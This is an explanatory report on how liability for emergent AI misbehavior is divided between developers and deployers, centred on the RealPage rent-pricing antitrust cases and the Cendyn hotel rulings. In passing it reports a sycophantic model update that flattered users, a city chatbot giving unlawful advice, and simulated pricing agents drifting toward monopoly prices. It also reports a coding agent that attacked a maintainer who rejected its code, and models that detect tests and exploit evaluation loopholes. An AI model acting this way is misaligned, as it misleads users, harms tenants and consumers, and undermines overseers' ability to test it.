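# How responsibility for emergent AI misbehavior is divided between developers and deployers

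## What is emergent misbehavior, and who stands behind a model in use?

Emergent misbehavior is harmful behavior that no one specified, carried out by an AI system. It can arise from the system's training, from a later change to the model, or from interactions with other systems in use. The person harmed often had no part in building or choosing the system, such as a tenant or job applicant. At least two parties might be held responsible. The developer is the firm that trained the model or built the product on top of it, which European law calls the "provider". The deployer is the firm or public body that uses the product in its own operations. Each can blame the other, the developer because it did not choose this use of its model, and the deployer because it had no way to look inside the model.

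The law has not settled how to divide responsibility between developers and deployers, and the question has become more pressing in the United States. Drawing on Bloomberg's coverage, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* that the White House would rather keep AI safe through lawsuits than through new rules, while experts doubt that existing US law covers agents that go rogue. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that gaps in liability remain, especially for model developers.

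### From the model to the tenant

An agent is an AI system that receives a goal, then works out and carries out the steps itself. In the case of an agent that sets rents, one company trains a general-purpose model that can draft letters, write code and answer questions on almost any subject. A software firm connects the model to lease records and market data, writes its standing instructions, and sells the result to landlords. A landlord with four thousand apartments buys it, sets its target (such as revenue) and decides whether a person must approve each price. A leasing manager works with it every day, and a tenant pays the rent it sets. The first two companies are both developers. Where the difference matters, this report calls them the model developer and the system builder. The landlord is the deployer and the manager is the user.

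The example is hypothetical but plausible. Firms often adapt general-purpose models to specialized uses, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report*. Anthropic has already let its model Claude set prices in a small real shop. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) cites this trial but warns that such deployments are too recent to have produced public data at scale.

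Sometimes one company is both the developer and the deployer. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for the AI summaries in its search results. Google had built the system and also ran it, so there was no one to share the liability with. Google argued that users can check for themselves and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this defense and treated the summaries as an expression of Google's own business, according to *AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026).

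*Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) describes how knowledge of an AI system is divided among the firms that develop, adapt and use it. The model developer knows the model's limits and failure modes, but not how customers will use it. An intermediate firm adapts the model for the setting where harm occurs, and is often smaller and less technically able than the developer. The business that finally uses the system understands its own purposes best, but may not know about weaknesses that others found earlier.

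In the rent example, the model developer may have learned from tests that its model pursues numerical targets too literally. But the developer doesn't know that a landlord has told the model to maximize revenue in a town where three rival landlords use the same product. The landlord knows the town but hasn't seen the tests.

Why does the knowledge not travel down the chain? Reed and colleagues give three reasons. Firms keep what they know about risks to themselves, most likely for commercial confidentiality. A firm may have created a risk without noticing. Or the risk may come from the way several firms' components work together, in which case nobody could have seen it before the system went into use. They conclude that placing the whole burden on any one party would make it liable for things outside its knowledge and control, though they would still keep the regulated business that uses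 the AI as the party primarily responsible. (Microsoft, which sells AI at several points in this chain, funded the research.)

The developer's knowledge of a model's failure modes is also incomplete. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations.

### Three places where the trouble starts

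Some misbehavior comes out of the original training. New York City's MyCity chatbot, which the city offered as a guide to business regulation, told business owners they could take a cut of their workers' tips, serve cheese that a rat had nibbled, and fire employees for reporting sexual harassment. The model generated these answers itself. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, points out that nobody at City Hall had written code telling the chatbot to give them.

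Updating a model can also cause emergent misbehavior. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that the company finished rolling out on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

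The automated tests and a trial with a small number of users looked good. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway, then began reversing it on April 28. OpenAI had not announced the change in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, so a business whose staff relied on ChatGPT that weekend was using a different product from the one it had on Wednesday without having been told. Deployers can also cause such changes, since fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data) can bring out misbehavior that nobody trained for.

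The last source is interaction among systems in use. When pricing algorithms arrive at prices above the competitive level without any human designing them to collude, researchers call it "autonomous algorithmic collusion", a definition that *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) takes from earlier experiments. In *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026), agents built on language models competed only against one another. Some set-ups drove prices close to the monopoly level. Others, which used summarized price histories and let each agent see its rivals' prices, settled at the competitive level.

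Those markets are simulated, and a real one would be messier. The result still matters for dividing responsibility, because tenants can overpay even if no single model is faulty. The system builder or the landlord may choose what an agent remembers and sees, and the company that trained the model may have no say in it.

### Who can be identified after an incident

Dividing responsibility for an incident requires knowing who the parties were. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, November 2026) is the largest recent attempt to identify them. It gathered 9,001 incidents from three public databases, covering January 2016 to September 2026, and compared 1,901 of them with filings to the US securities regulator by the companies involved. The study mainly examines disclosure to investors, but the researchers first had to determine who stood behind each system.

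Claude Opus 5.5 coded the records, and every label required a word-for-word quotation from the record. The definitions follow the EU's AI Act. The deployer is the party whose use of the system, under its own authority, led to the harm. The provider is the party that developed the system and put it on the market, or into service, under its own name. The upstream provider is the party that supplied the component that failed or through which the harm occurred, such as the general model inside another company's product. For each position, the coder recorded whether the party was named in the sources, described but not named, or unknown.

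Two of their examples show how uneven the results are. Google was the provider when its Gemini chatbot told a student to die, but there was no deployer because the student was using it privately. In the other example, a warehouse machine punctured a can of bear repellent and injured Amazon workers. Amazon was the deployer, and the machine's maker remained unknown.

Allmendinger and colleagues do not publish how often they could identify each position, and the rate cannot be calculated from the 1,901 incidents because that group includes only incidents for which the coder had already identified a company registered with the securities regulator as the provider or deployer. A more informative figure is that 1,706 of the 3,828 incidents involving malicious use, or 45%, had no named provider or deployer. Counting upstream providers added only 53 incidents, but that number excludes privately held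 companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, so it is a poor measure of how often incidents involve an underlying general model.

Agreement between coders also suggests that the maker of a system is easier to identify from public records than the organization that used it. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, two AI coders scored 0.86 to 0.92 when identifying providers and 0.66 to 0.84 when identifying deployers.

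Other records leave out the developer instead. An older version of the MIT Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* lists the developer as unknown in almost half of reported incidents. Some records name neither the developer nor the deployer. In February 2026, a coding agent calling itself "MJ Rathbun" published a personal attack on Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who maintains a widely used piece of software, after the agent's proposed code was rejected. The AI Incident Database entry identifies neither the agent's operator nor the model it ran on.

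### Four legal routes

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and EU law has a close counterpart. Competitors who arrive at the same high price by each watching the market, without an agreement, do not break that rule. This makes the rule hard to apply to emergent misbehavior, because two landlords' agents might keep rents high without any agreement between humans. Economists use a different test. In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (2026), high prices count as a cartel only if an agent that undercuts its rival would meet price cuts that make the undercutting unprofitable. Courts look for an agreement instead, and one form, the hub-and-spoke conspiracy, fits software vendors well. In this kind of conspiracy, competitors (the spokes) fix prices through a common partner (the hub), and an agreement among the competitors themselves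 (the rim) connects them.

Negligence is liability for failing to take reasonable care. The claimant has to show that the defendant owed a duty, fell short of what a reasonable party in its position would have done, and so caused a foreseeable kind of harm. Under a well-known formula, skipping a precaution is careless when its burden, B, is less than the probability of harm, P, times the size of the loss, L. For example, if leaving out a $5,000 safeguard creates a 1% chance of a $1 million loss, the expected loss is $10,000, so a developer that leaves it out is careless.

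*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) predicts that courts will hold developers, as experts, to a different standard of care from everyday users, and that developers will reply that the benefits of AI agents far outweigh even large risks. Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, raises a more basic problem for emergent conduct, questioning whether negligence is an adequate framework at all if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk. A tenant could then suffer a loss and have no one to sue for carelessness, because the developer and the landlord had both taken reasonable care.

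Strict product liability makes the seller of a defective product pay for the harm it causes, without proof of carelessness. The defect may be in the design, the manufacture or the warnings. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced or avoided the danger. This approach shifts responsibility toward the makers, but courts are still working out how far it applies to software. *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices* (2026) finds no settled product-liability doctrine for AI legal-research tools that invent cases, but notes that a New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims over an algorithm's design proceed against ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. For now, a lawyer who signs a filing that contains invented cases is responsible for them, whichever tool wrote the draft.

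Contracts determine what the firms in the chain owe one another. The software firm's terms may cap the damages a landlord can recover, or include an indemnity, which is a promise by one party to cover the other's liability. The tenant didn't sign these terms, so they generally cannot take away the tenant's claim, but they affect which firm bears the cost. Contract law must also address deals that an agent makes by itself. Reed and colleagues point to a United Nations model law that makes the party using an automated contracting system responsible for its transactions, unless the other side knew or should have known that the system was acting in an unintended way.

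### Liability, blame and three standards

Legal liability means that a court or regulator can force a party to pay money or to stop or change what it is doing. Moral responsibility concerns who deserves blame and who ought to act. A firm can be strictly liable even if it took every reasonable precaution. It can also behave badly and owe nothing, because no rule covers the harm or the victim cannot prove what caused it.

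Farrar reports a proposal from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center that assigns responsibility with almost no reference to blame. Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain compare AI systems to dogs under medieval English law, and sort them by how dangerous they are and whether they have an accountable owner. Under this scheme MyCity is a Pomeranian, a low-risk system with a clear owner, so the city must correct its errors and compensate anyone they harm.

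Expert surveys usually measure responsibility in the other sense, who ought to act. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts assigned primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to governments, regulators and standards bodies. The study's reasoning is that deployers and users would step in too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. This is persuasive for cyberattacks and weapons, but much less so for an inflated rent, which the landlord could have checked before sending out the lease.

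Knowledge, control and foreseeability recur as standards across the legal routes. Knowledge covers what a party knew about a danger and what it ought to have known. *Operational Agency* (2026) cites the American rule that holds a manufacturer to the knowledge and skill of an expert, and proposes extending it so that developers are treated as knowing the risks reflected in their training data. Taken literally, this would treat them as knowing about almost every risk, since a large model's training data touches on nearly all of them.

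Control is the power to change, limit, watch or stop the system when it matters. OpenAI, for example, could withdraw its GPT-4o update within about a day, and a landlord can require a person to approve every price. Reed and colleagues adopt the view of the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that coherent accountability requires the same party to have knowledge and control at the same time, which a long supply chain tends to prevent.

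Foreseeability concerns whether a reasonable party in that position would have expected harm of this kind. The answer depends heavily on how broadly a court defines the kind of harm. Some scholars argue that AI systems' failures to behave as intended are foreseeable as a class, even when the particular failure is not. *Acting with AI* (2026) accepts that this helps establish a duty of care, but objects that it does not help with the harder problem of allocating fault among several parties. According to *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026), tort law has so far handled AI by relying on either the user's control or the developer's foresight, and emergent actions weaken both at once.

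The three standards can point to different parties. In the rent example, the model developer knew most about the model's tendencies, while the landlord controlled price approval. The software firm was probably best placed to foresee that rival landlords in one town would run the same agent, because it had the list of customers.

Pricing software has the fullest enforcement record for testing these standards, because authorities have pursued both its makers and its users over the same conduct. An unlawful agreement takes at least two parties, so an enforcer that pursues the vendor has good reason to name its customers too, as US authorities did with the rent-software company RealPage and several large landlords. Overcharges also affect many tenants at once, which makes both public enforcement and class actions worth the cost. But the record mainly concerns software designed to use competitors'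 data, so it is a better guide to shared responsibility than to harm that nobody expected.

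## How were RealPage and the landlords who used it held responsible?

RealPage is the largest US provider of software that recommends rents for apartment buildings. In late 2022, renters began suing both the developer and its deployers over these rents, naming RealPage and about 50 of the largest apartment owners and operators (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). On August 23, 2024, the Justice Department and several states brought an antitrust suit against RealPage over the same rents, and in January 2025 they added as defendants six property management companies that used the software.

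No trial has tested the claims. The fullest account of how RealPage's software worked comes from the government, which was suing the company, and RealPage disputes that the software pushed rents up.

### From private leases to a recommended rent

RealPage licenses three pricing products. Lease Rent Options relies mainly on landlords to enter data about their competitors. YieldStar and AI Revenue Management (AIRM) are at the center of the case because they collected such data automatically. According to the Justice Department's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), which explains the federal settlement to the public, the data included rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy forecasts. RealPage pulled them from the software that landlords already used to collect rent and track repairs.

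AIRM uses three predictive models. AI Demand estimates how likely a prospective tenant is to apply for an apartment in a given building. Before the landlord has approved a renewal offer, AI Supply I estimates how likely a current tenant is to renew. AI Supply II makes the same estimate once the landlord has approved a specific rent. RealPage trained these models on data from many competing landlords.

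When it runs, the software applies the models to one building. It forecasts how many apartments will become available and how many people will want them, then compares these forecasts with the number of leases the landlord wants to sign by the end of the leasing period. A "market response curve" shows how demand for a floor plan, such as all two-bedroom apartments with the same layout, changes with price. The software uses these inputs to recommend a rent for the floor plan and then a price for each apartment.

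The plaintiffs' amended complaint, reprinted in the Federal Register (2025), alleged that AIRM and YieldStar also used competitors' private data, including data on future occupancy, to price both floor plans and individual apartments. A landlord's records could therefore affect a rival's rent both through the trained model and through the software's calculation for the rival's building.

Rules called "guardrails" could then override the result. For example, the software calculated a floor and a ceiling from competitors' rents. It did not recommend prices below the floor, but it could recommend prices above the ceiling.

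Suppose the floor for a two-bedroom apartment is $1,400 and the ceiling is $1,800. On a slow day, the software calculates a best price of $1,350, but the landlord sees a recommendation of $1,400. On a busy day, it calculates $1,850, and the landlord sees $1,850. The calculated prices average $1,600, while the recommendations average $1,625. Even if the models are right on average, the recommendations will be too high, because the rule raises prices that fall below the floor but doesn't lower prices that exceed the ceiling.

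Another guardrail raised the recommended rent once a floor plan had reached its target occupancy. The software could also lower its target number of leases, which makes apartments look scarcer and so affects the price. In their complaint, published in the Federal Register, the plaintiffs alleged that RealPage intended its guardrails to keep prices artificially high or limit decreases, and that its products discouraged discounts and negotiation.

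Landlords did not have to follow RealPage's recommendations (Fortune, 2025), but the plaintiffs alleged that the company worked to make refusals rare. They said it made recommended prices easy to accept and slow to decline, and pushed customers to turn on "auto-accept", which puts a recommended price into effect without review if it falls within preset limits. RealPage employees called pricing advisors also worked with customers, and the complaint in the Federal Register describes them as a "check and balance" on property managers.

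### What the Justice Department alleged

The department made two claims against RealPage and the landlords together, and a further claim against RealPage alone.

The information-sharing claim was that RealPage and the landlords had agreed to share and use competitively sensitive data, in breach of Section 1 of the Sherman Act. The data mattered because a landlord that knows its rivals' signed rents and expected vacancies has less reason to undercut them, whatever the software recommends.

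In its alignment claim, the department focused on the product's design. Each landlord had its own contract with RealPage, and the department argued that by agreeing to use AIRM or YieldStar as RealPage had designed them, competing landlords aligned how they set rents, priced amenities and managed occupancy. Unlike a hub-and-spoke conspiracy claim, this theory does not require an agreement among the landlords themselves. It is also legally weaker. In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, a federal appeals court rejected a comparable argument about hotel-pricing software that did not pool confidential data.

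The monopolization claim fell under Section 2 of the same act and named only RealPage. The department alleged that RealPage's contracts had given it so much data from landlords that rival software firms could not compete unless they signed similar contracts. The landlords supplied the data, but the department did not accuse them of helping to build a monopoly.

For the claims against both RealPage and landlords, the department offered evidence of what each knew. RealPage and landlords had both used the phrase "a rising tide" lifting all ships to explain that the software would move a building's prices in a similar way to the top and bottom of the market. On its own, this could be ordinary sales talk about a strong rental market.

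Other remarks are harder to explain away. When the Justice Department announced the first complaint, it cited a RealPage executive who had told a landlord that competitor data could reveal days when the landlord "may have a $50 increase instead of a $10 increase". It also cited a landlord who liked the product because the algorithm used other subscribers' proprietary data to suggest rents, and who added, "That's classic price fixing".

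That comment is strong evidence of what the landlord who made it knew, but much weaker evidence of what the dozens of others knew. The Justice Department nevertheless alleged that Pinnacle, a property manager in the case, and other landlord users "understand this likely effect", meaning the alignment of their prices. It did so in a statement explaining its proposed settlement of September 2026 with Pinnacle, and it made the same allegation about Willow Bridge, another manager. The allegation is plausible for firms that sent private data to RealPage and knew that competitors did the same, but it would be less plausible for a small landlord who bought a pricing tool without asking where its numbers came from.

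Like the software firm in the earlier rent example, RealPage knew how many buildings in a city used its products. North Carolina's attorney general, Jeff Jackson, alleged that RealPage's customers relied on it to price roughly a third of one- and two-bedroom apartments around Charlotte, Raleigh and Durham, according to WSOC-TV.

### The federal settlement, one control at a time

The Justice Department and RealPage filed a proposed settlement on November 24, 2025, and the court has since entered it. In *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*, Dixon (2026) reported on May 19 that a federal judge in North Carolina had approved the settlement, and the Justice Department (2026) referred to the final judgment as "entered" in a July filing. The judgment lasts seven years, but the department can end it after four.

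RealPage may no longer use other owners' private data when its software calculates a price for a particular building. It may use the owner's own data and public information, such as advertised rents. The Justice Department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) allows two exceptions. If a building has less than two years of history and its owner has nothing comparable, RealPage can use data from a differently owned building in another metropolitan area. RealPage can also continue limited use of market surveys from before September 30, 2024.

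RealPage may still train its models on competitors' private data, but only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from an active lease. Only about 7% of US leases run longer than a year, so the parties treat any database copy that is at least 16 months old as free of active leases. Even then, RealPage cannot use other owners' rents to calculate a market rent or rank buildings by price, though it can use them to train AI Supply II, which needs renewal offers to predict renewals. RealPage must retrain any model that does not meet these rules.

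A model trained on old data could still learn the peculiarities of one city's rental market, so new models are not allowed to identify geographic effects below the national level. The three existing AIRM models can identify them down to the state level, which the department considered safe because states tend to be larger than the local markets in its complaint.

**Features and overrides.** The rules on product features mostly return choices to the landlord:

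| Feature | What RealPage must now do |
|---|---|
| Auto-accept | Require each customer to set its own limits, including the largest increase or decrease |
| Limit on daily price changes | Apply the same percentage to increases and decreases, and let the customer choose it |
| Price floor and ceiling | Let customers allow prices to fall below the floor by as much as they can exceed the ceiling |
| Rule for full floor plans | Use only the building's own information |
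| Target number of leases | Stop reducing the target, except to round it |
| Rejecting a price | Put no prohibition, penalty or obstacle in the way |

RealPage also cannot reward customers for accepting its recommended prices, or its own staff for persuading them to. It may not discuss pricing strategies, or market trends based on private data, at meetings of its customers.

The department chooses a monitor, subject to the court's approval, who checks RealPage's compliance for three years and can stay for up to 18 months more. RealPage pays for the monitor. The department can also inspect the software's code and demand documents that describe how RealPage trains its models and sets prices.

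Under its settlement with the government, RealPage pays no damages and admits no wrongdoing, but it agreed to help the government pursue its customers. It must make at least 25 employees available for up to 100 hours of interviews, supply documents and provide witnesses. The interviews and other help depended on RealPage also settling with certain states.

The settlement's line between training and runtime is the part most likely to be useful for other AI systems. It separates the data a model learns from, which comes from many firms, and the data it uses when it acts for one of them. The rent a rival signed last week could help a landlord decide not to undercut that rival. Once that rent is 16 months old and mixed with data from a whole state, it mostly helps a model estimate how tenants respond to a rent increase. The department judged the remaining risk acceptable for these three models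 in this industry, and stressed that the right limits depend on the facts of each market.

The settlement makes it harder for the software to share landlords' confidential data, but it does not require competing landlords to use different software. Two landlords on the same street can still run the same trained models on the same advertised rents, and they may well get similar recommended rents.

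During the public comment period, the American Antitrust Institute, a nonprofit, submitted a critique of the settlement by David Fisher. According to the institute's summary (2026), Fisher questioned whether the terms would stop RealPage from acting as an "algorithmic cartel manager" in rental housing. The department received eight comments in all and still considered the settlement adequate, according to the Federal Register's *Response of Plaintiff United States to Public Comments* (2026).

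The settlement also affects landlords, although they did not sign it. They must now choose the floor, the auto-accept limits and the daily cap themselves, whereas before they could say these settings came with the product. If a landlord lets the software accept increases of up to 8% without review, and rents across a city rise together, that landlord will find it harder to blame the developer for the setting.

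### RealPage's account of its effect on rents

RealPage denies wrongdoing. In the company's statement on the settlement, its lawyer, Stephen Weissman, said the department had been willing to "bless the legality" of RealPage's "prior and planned product changes". He also complained of misinformation about the software and argued that RealPage's past use of private data had led to lower rents and fewer vacancies. The reasoning is that the private data included the rents tenants actually paid, which are typically lower than the rents landlords advertise.

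If RealPage is right, the ban on private runtime data might even raise some rents, because software that sees only advertised rents could overestimate what competitors are charging and recommend too much. But this argument does not account for the hard floor, which would push recommendations upward however accurate the data was. It also does not establish what landlords did with better information. A landlord who knew a rival's true rent might match a discount or decide that no discount was necessary.

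No court has decided which effect was larger. The settlements make a ruling less likely, because each one removes a defendant that might have gone to trial.

### What the landlords paid

Most of the money comes from the renters' class action in Tennessee. On October 15, 2026, the court gave final approval to 37 settlements with 41 defendants, worth $359,925,000, according to *RealPage Federal Antitrust Class Action*, a page by Hausfeld, one of the law firms leading the case. The defendants include Greystar, Equity Residential, Camden and other very large landlords. They deny wrongdoing but have agreed to pay and to change their business practices.

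The class covers people who paid rent between October 18, 2018 and November 21, 2025 at a property licensed to use RealPage's software. They have until January 29, 2027 to file a claim. They do not have to show that the software set their rent or that the landlord accepted its recommendation.

US antitrust law lets a successful private claimant recover three times its losses, plus legal costs, so even a landlord that thought it had a good defense could prefer to settle for a known sum. The size of the settlement fund is therefore a poor measure of how much rents rose or how much each landlord was to blame.

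States have collected smaller amounts. Greystar, which manages more than 820,000 apartments, agreed to pay nine states $7 million, Courthouse News reports. That is less than $9 for each apartment it manages, including those outside the nine states. LivCor, a Blackstone subsidiary, also agreed to pay nine states $7 million in penalties, according to Law360's *Blackstone's LivCor Cuts $7M Rent-Fixing Deal With 9 States*. A judge approved that settlement in June 2026, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation* (2026).

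The District of Columbia brought its own case and, after earlier settlements, settled with two more landlords for $9.3 million, according to Law360's *DC Inks $9.3M Deals With 2 More Landlords In RealPage Case*. Kentucky has also settled with Greystar.

The federal government has mainly used settlements to change landlords' conduct. A judge approved the government's settlement with Greystar in March 2026, and the government filed proposed settlements with Willow Bridge in July and Pinnacle in September. WSOC-TV reports that Greystar has agreed to stop using RealPage to set rents.

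### What RealPage has paid, and what it still faces

RealPage does not appear to have paid renters or states anything so far. It is a defendant in the renters' class action, but the official settlement site, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*, does not list it among the settling defendants. The court's approval in October therefore did not end the case against RealPage.

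In October 2026, the judge in Tennessee refused to let state attorneys general join negotiations over a possible further settlement but said he would consider their objections to its terms, according to Law360's *Judge Rejects Updated AG Bid To Join RealPage Deal Talks*.

The states' own claims continue. RealPage has argued that its federal settlement leaves nothing for them to pursue in North Carolina, and the states have asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. Their position is reasonable because a promise to change the software does not compensate anyone for past harm, and the federal settlement was never meant to settle the states' claims.

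Five other attorneys general, from the District of Columbia, Kentucky, Maryland, New Jersey and Washington, can seek fines and court orders against RealPage and landlords. They cannot bring claims on behalf of their residents, because a federal judge ruled in July 2026 that the private settlements bar such claims, according to Law360's *AG Fines, Not Damages Allowed After RealPage Renter Deals*. The judge in the District of Columbia's local case has canceled the jury trial date of March 29, 2027, according to Law360's *RealPage, Landlords Get DC Antitrust Trial Delayed*.

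### Did the maker redesign while the users paid?

Broadly, as of December 2026, RealPage has accepted detailed rules about its product and paid no damages, while landlords have agreed to pay hundreds of millions of dollars. This pattern does not establish a principle for dividing responsibility, because much of it comes from who sued and what they asked for.

The Justice Department wanted to change how the market worked. It said that at trial it would have sought court orders against RealPage sharing data, aligning prices and hosting discussions of strategy, but it did not list damages. The renters wanted compensation, and the landlords had collected their rent. The lack of a federal payment is therefore weak evidence of how much blame the department thought RealPage deserved.

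The word "redesign" also overstates how much the settlement forced RealPage to change. According to The Real Deal's *RealPage settles DOJ antitrust suit* (2025), the company committed to changes it had already made to its platform. The settlement does stop RealPage from reversing those changes and lets outsiders check them, but the threat of litigation may have changed the product more than the final judgment did.

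Some landlords accepted limits on their conduct as well as paying settlements. Not all of them paid, and some that Hausfeld lists as defendants, including Essex and UDR, are not on the list of those that settled. RealPage could still owe a large sum. Antitrust defendants are jointly and severally liable, so a claimant can seek the whole loss from any one of them, and a company that stays in a case after others settle can be taking a serious risk.

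The three standards suggest that RealPage and the landlords shared responsibility, but for different reasons. RealPage had more control over the software's design and was best placed to foresee what would happen when many landlords in one city used it. Landlords controlled whether to accept a price, and at least some of them knew that the price relied on rivals' private data.

RealPage is an easier case than emergent misbehavior because the government alleged that the harm came from the design. Somebody at RealPage had to decide to make the floor stricter than the ceiling. An inspector can find such a rule in the code, and a court can order the company to make it symmetrical.

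If a model learned by itself to resist price cuts, there would be no such rule to find. The limits on runtime data and the landlord's right to reject a price would still apply. But the ban on a lopsided guardrail would not help much, because the model could produce the same lopsided prices without one.

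## When does sharing pricing software make its users liable?

The RealPage landlords settled before any court decided whether their use of the software amounted to price-fixing. Courts have ruled on similar claims about two other vendors, Cendyn and Yardi. For each vendor, one court let the claim go ahead and another rejected it. The rulings depended on whether the plaintiffs could point to an agreement among the users, and on whose data the software used.

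### From parallel use to an agreement

Suppose two landlords on the same street buy the same pricing program and both raise their rents. Their separate contracts with the vendor do not make them conspirators. US courts call the matching rent increases parallel conduct, which is lawful even if each landlord knows what the other is doing. To prove a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, the plaintiffs must also prove an agreement between the landlords themselves, known as the rim.

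An agreement among competing landlords, the "rim" of a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, matters because it reduces their fear of being undercut. A landlord acting alone takes a risk when it follows a high price recommendation, because the building next door may charge less. If both landlords have committed to the vendor's prices, that risk largely disappears.

Competitors rarely write such a commitment down, but courts can infer it from parallel conduct combined with other evidence, called "plus factors". The Third Circuit's *Cornish-Adebiyi v. Caesars Entertainment, Inc.* (2026) lists a motive to conspire, conduct against a firm's own interests, and signs of a traditional conspiracy, such as an exchange of assurances.

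Plaintiffs can also show that competitors accepted a common invitation. This argument comes from *Interstate Circuit*, a 1939 Supreme Court case in which a cinema chain proposed restrictions to several film distributors. Each distributor knew that the chain had asked the others and that the plan needed their cooperation. The distributors joined a conspiracy by going along with the plan, even without a prior agreement among themselves.

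Under a test quoted in the Alameda County Superior Court's *Mach v. Yardi Systems, Inc* (2025), each member of a conspiracy must know enough to infer that others are involved, but need not know how many there are or exactly how far the plan extends. A landlord could therefore join a conspiracy without seeing the vendor's customer list.

If competitors agree on prices, the agreement is illegal "per se", so plaintiffs do not have to prove that it harmed the market. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

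The stage of a case also matters. When defendants ask a judge to dismiss a complaint, the judge assumes its factual allegations are true and decides whether they make a conspiracy plausible. At summary judgment, the judge looks at the evidence and decides whether a trial is needed. Of the four main rulings on Cendyn and Yardi, only *Mach* came at summary judgment.

### Las Vegas: licenses without a rim

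In *Gibson v. Cendyn*, hotel guests sued Cendyn and the operators of several hotels on the Las Vegas Strip, including Caesars, Wynn and Treasure Island. The hotels continuously supplied price and occupancy data to GuestRev, a program that recommended room rates at least once a day. A related tool collected competitors' public prices. Hotels could put GuestRev on "autopilot", which sent its prices directly to their systems, and employees needed special permission to override a price. The guests alleged that Cendyn advertised a 90% acceptance rate for GuestRev's recommendations.

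The plaintiffs did not allege that Cendyn pooled the hotels' confidential data or used one hotel's data to price another's rooms. The hotels also started using the software at different times, with Caesars starting in 2004 and others following over the next decade.

The guests originally made two claims. One was a hub-and-spoke claim that the hotels had agreed among themselves to use the software and follow its prices. The trial court dismissed it, and the guests appealed but later dropped that part of the appeal. Their remaining claim was that the hotels' separate licenses with Cendyn had together raised prices.

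The Ninth Circuit, which covers the western states, rejected this argument in *Gibson v. Cendyn Group, LLC* in August 2025. It held that Section 1 of the Sherman Act requires a causal link between the disputed agreement and a restraint on competition in the relevant market, in this case hotel rooms on the Las Vegas Strip. Plaintiffs must therefore show more than a contract followed by higher prices.

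The judges looked for that link in the hotels' incentives and ability to compete. On incentives, they imagined several hotels buying the same market research. If it showed that guests like to sleep late after a night at the casino, the hotels might all start charging for late check-out. Guests would pay more, but each hotel would still want to win customers from the others.

The judges considered whether the licenses limited hotels' ability to compete. They found that the licenses covered the supply of software and payment for it, and did not restrict what a hotel could charge for a room. Hotels could reject Cendyn's recommendations or use other products. A hotel that accepted most recommendations might do so because it trusted them or found them convenient.

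The freedom to reject a price mattered so much because the guests had dropped their claim that the hotels had agreed with each other. The Ninth Circuit contrasted the case with one from 1960 in which car dealers circulated a price list. The dealers did not have to follow the list, but they had agreed to use it as a starting point, and that was illegal. The court also said its analysis might change if a vendor shared hotels' confidential information. It did not decide whether a firm restrains trade by giving a vendor binding power over its prices, a question that could arise if a landlord gave up its right to overrule an AI agent.

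The Justice Department and the American Antitrust Institute had both submitted briefs in the case. The department objected to the trial court's reasoning, arguing that competitors can fix prices through an algorithm that pools no confidential data, and that a recommendation can be part of an illegal agreement even if nobody has to follow it. The institute developed its objections further in a later case about Atlantic City hotels. According to Berger Montague (2025), the firm of the institute's lawyer, he or she argued that dismissing such claims gave competitors a dangerously simple roadmap for algorithmic price-fixing.

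The department's two points are legally correct, and the appeals court accepted the second when it discussed the car dealers. But neither could help the guests, because they no longer claimed that the hotels had agreed on anything. The institute's more practical worry is that if firms can coordinate by quietly buying the same product, a rule that requires proof of an agreement will miss some of them.

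The court refused the guests' request for a rehearing, as Mealey's reported in December in *9th Circuit Says No Dice To AI Casino Hotel Pricing Antitrust Rehearing* (2025). The guests then petitioned the Supreme Court (No. 25-1109), asking whether agreements between a shared pricing vendor and competing firms are "categorically exempt" from the rule of reason. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on April 20, 2026, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Turns Away Price-Fixing Case Against Vegas Hotels* (2026). This leaves the Ninth Circuit's ruling in force in the western states, but it does not mean that the Supreme Court agrees with it.

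### Atlantic City: the same vendor, with a rim

Guests of Atlantic City casino-hotels also sued over Cendyn's software, and a New Jersey trial court dismissed their case as too similar to the one in Las Vegas. On July 29, 2026, the Third Circuit reversed. It was the first federal appeals court to let an algorithmic price-fixing claim survive a motion to dismiss, according to Arnold & Porter's *Leaving Las Vegas* (2026).

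These guests had kept their hub-and-spoke claim and said more about the data. They alleged that Cendyn's Rainmaker platform processed each hotel's private, real-time prices and occupancy "along with" the same data from its competitors. The trial judge had wanted more detail about how the software exchanged information. The appeals court thought this unfair because the guests could hardly explain proprietary software before they had a chance to examine it.

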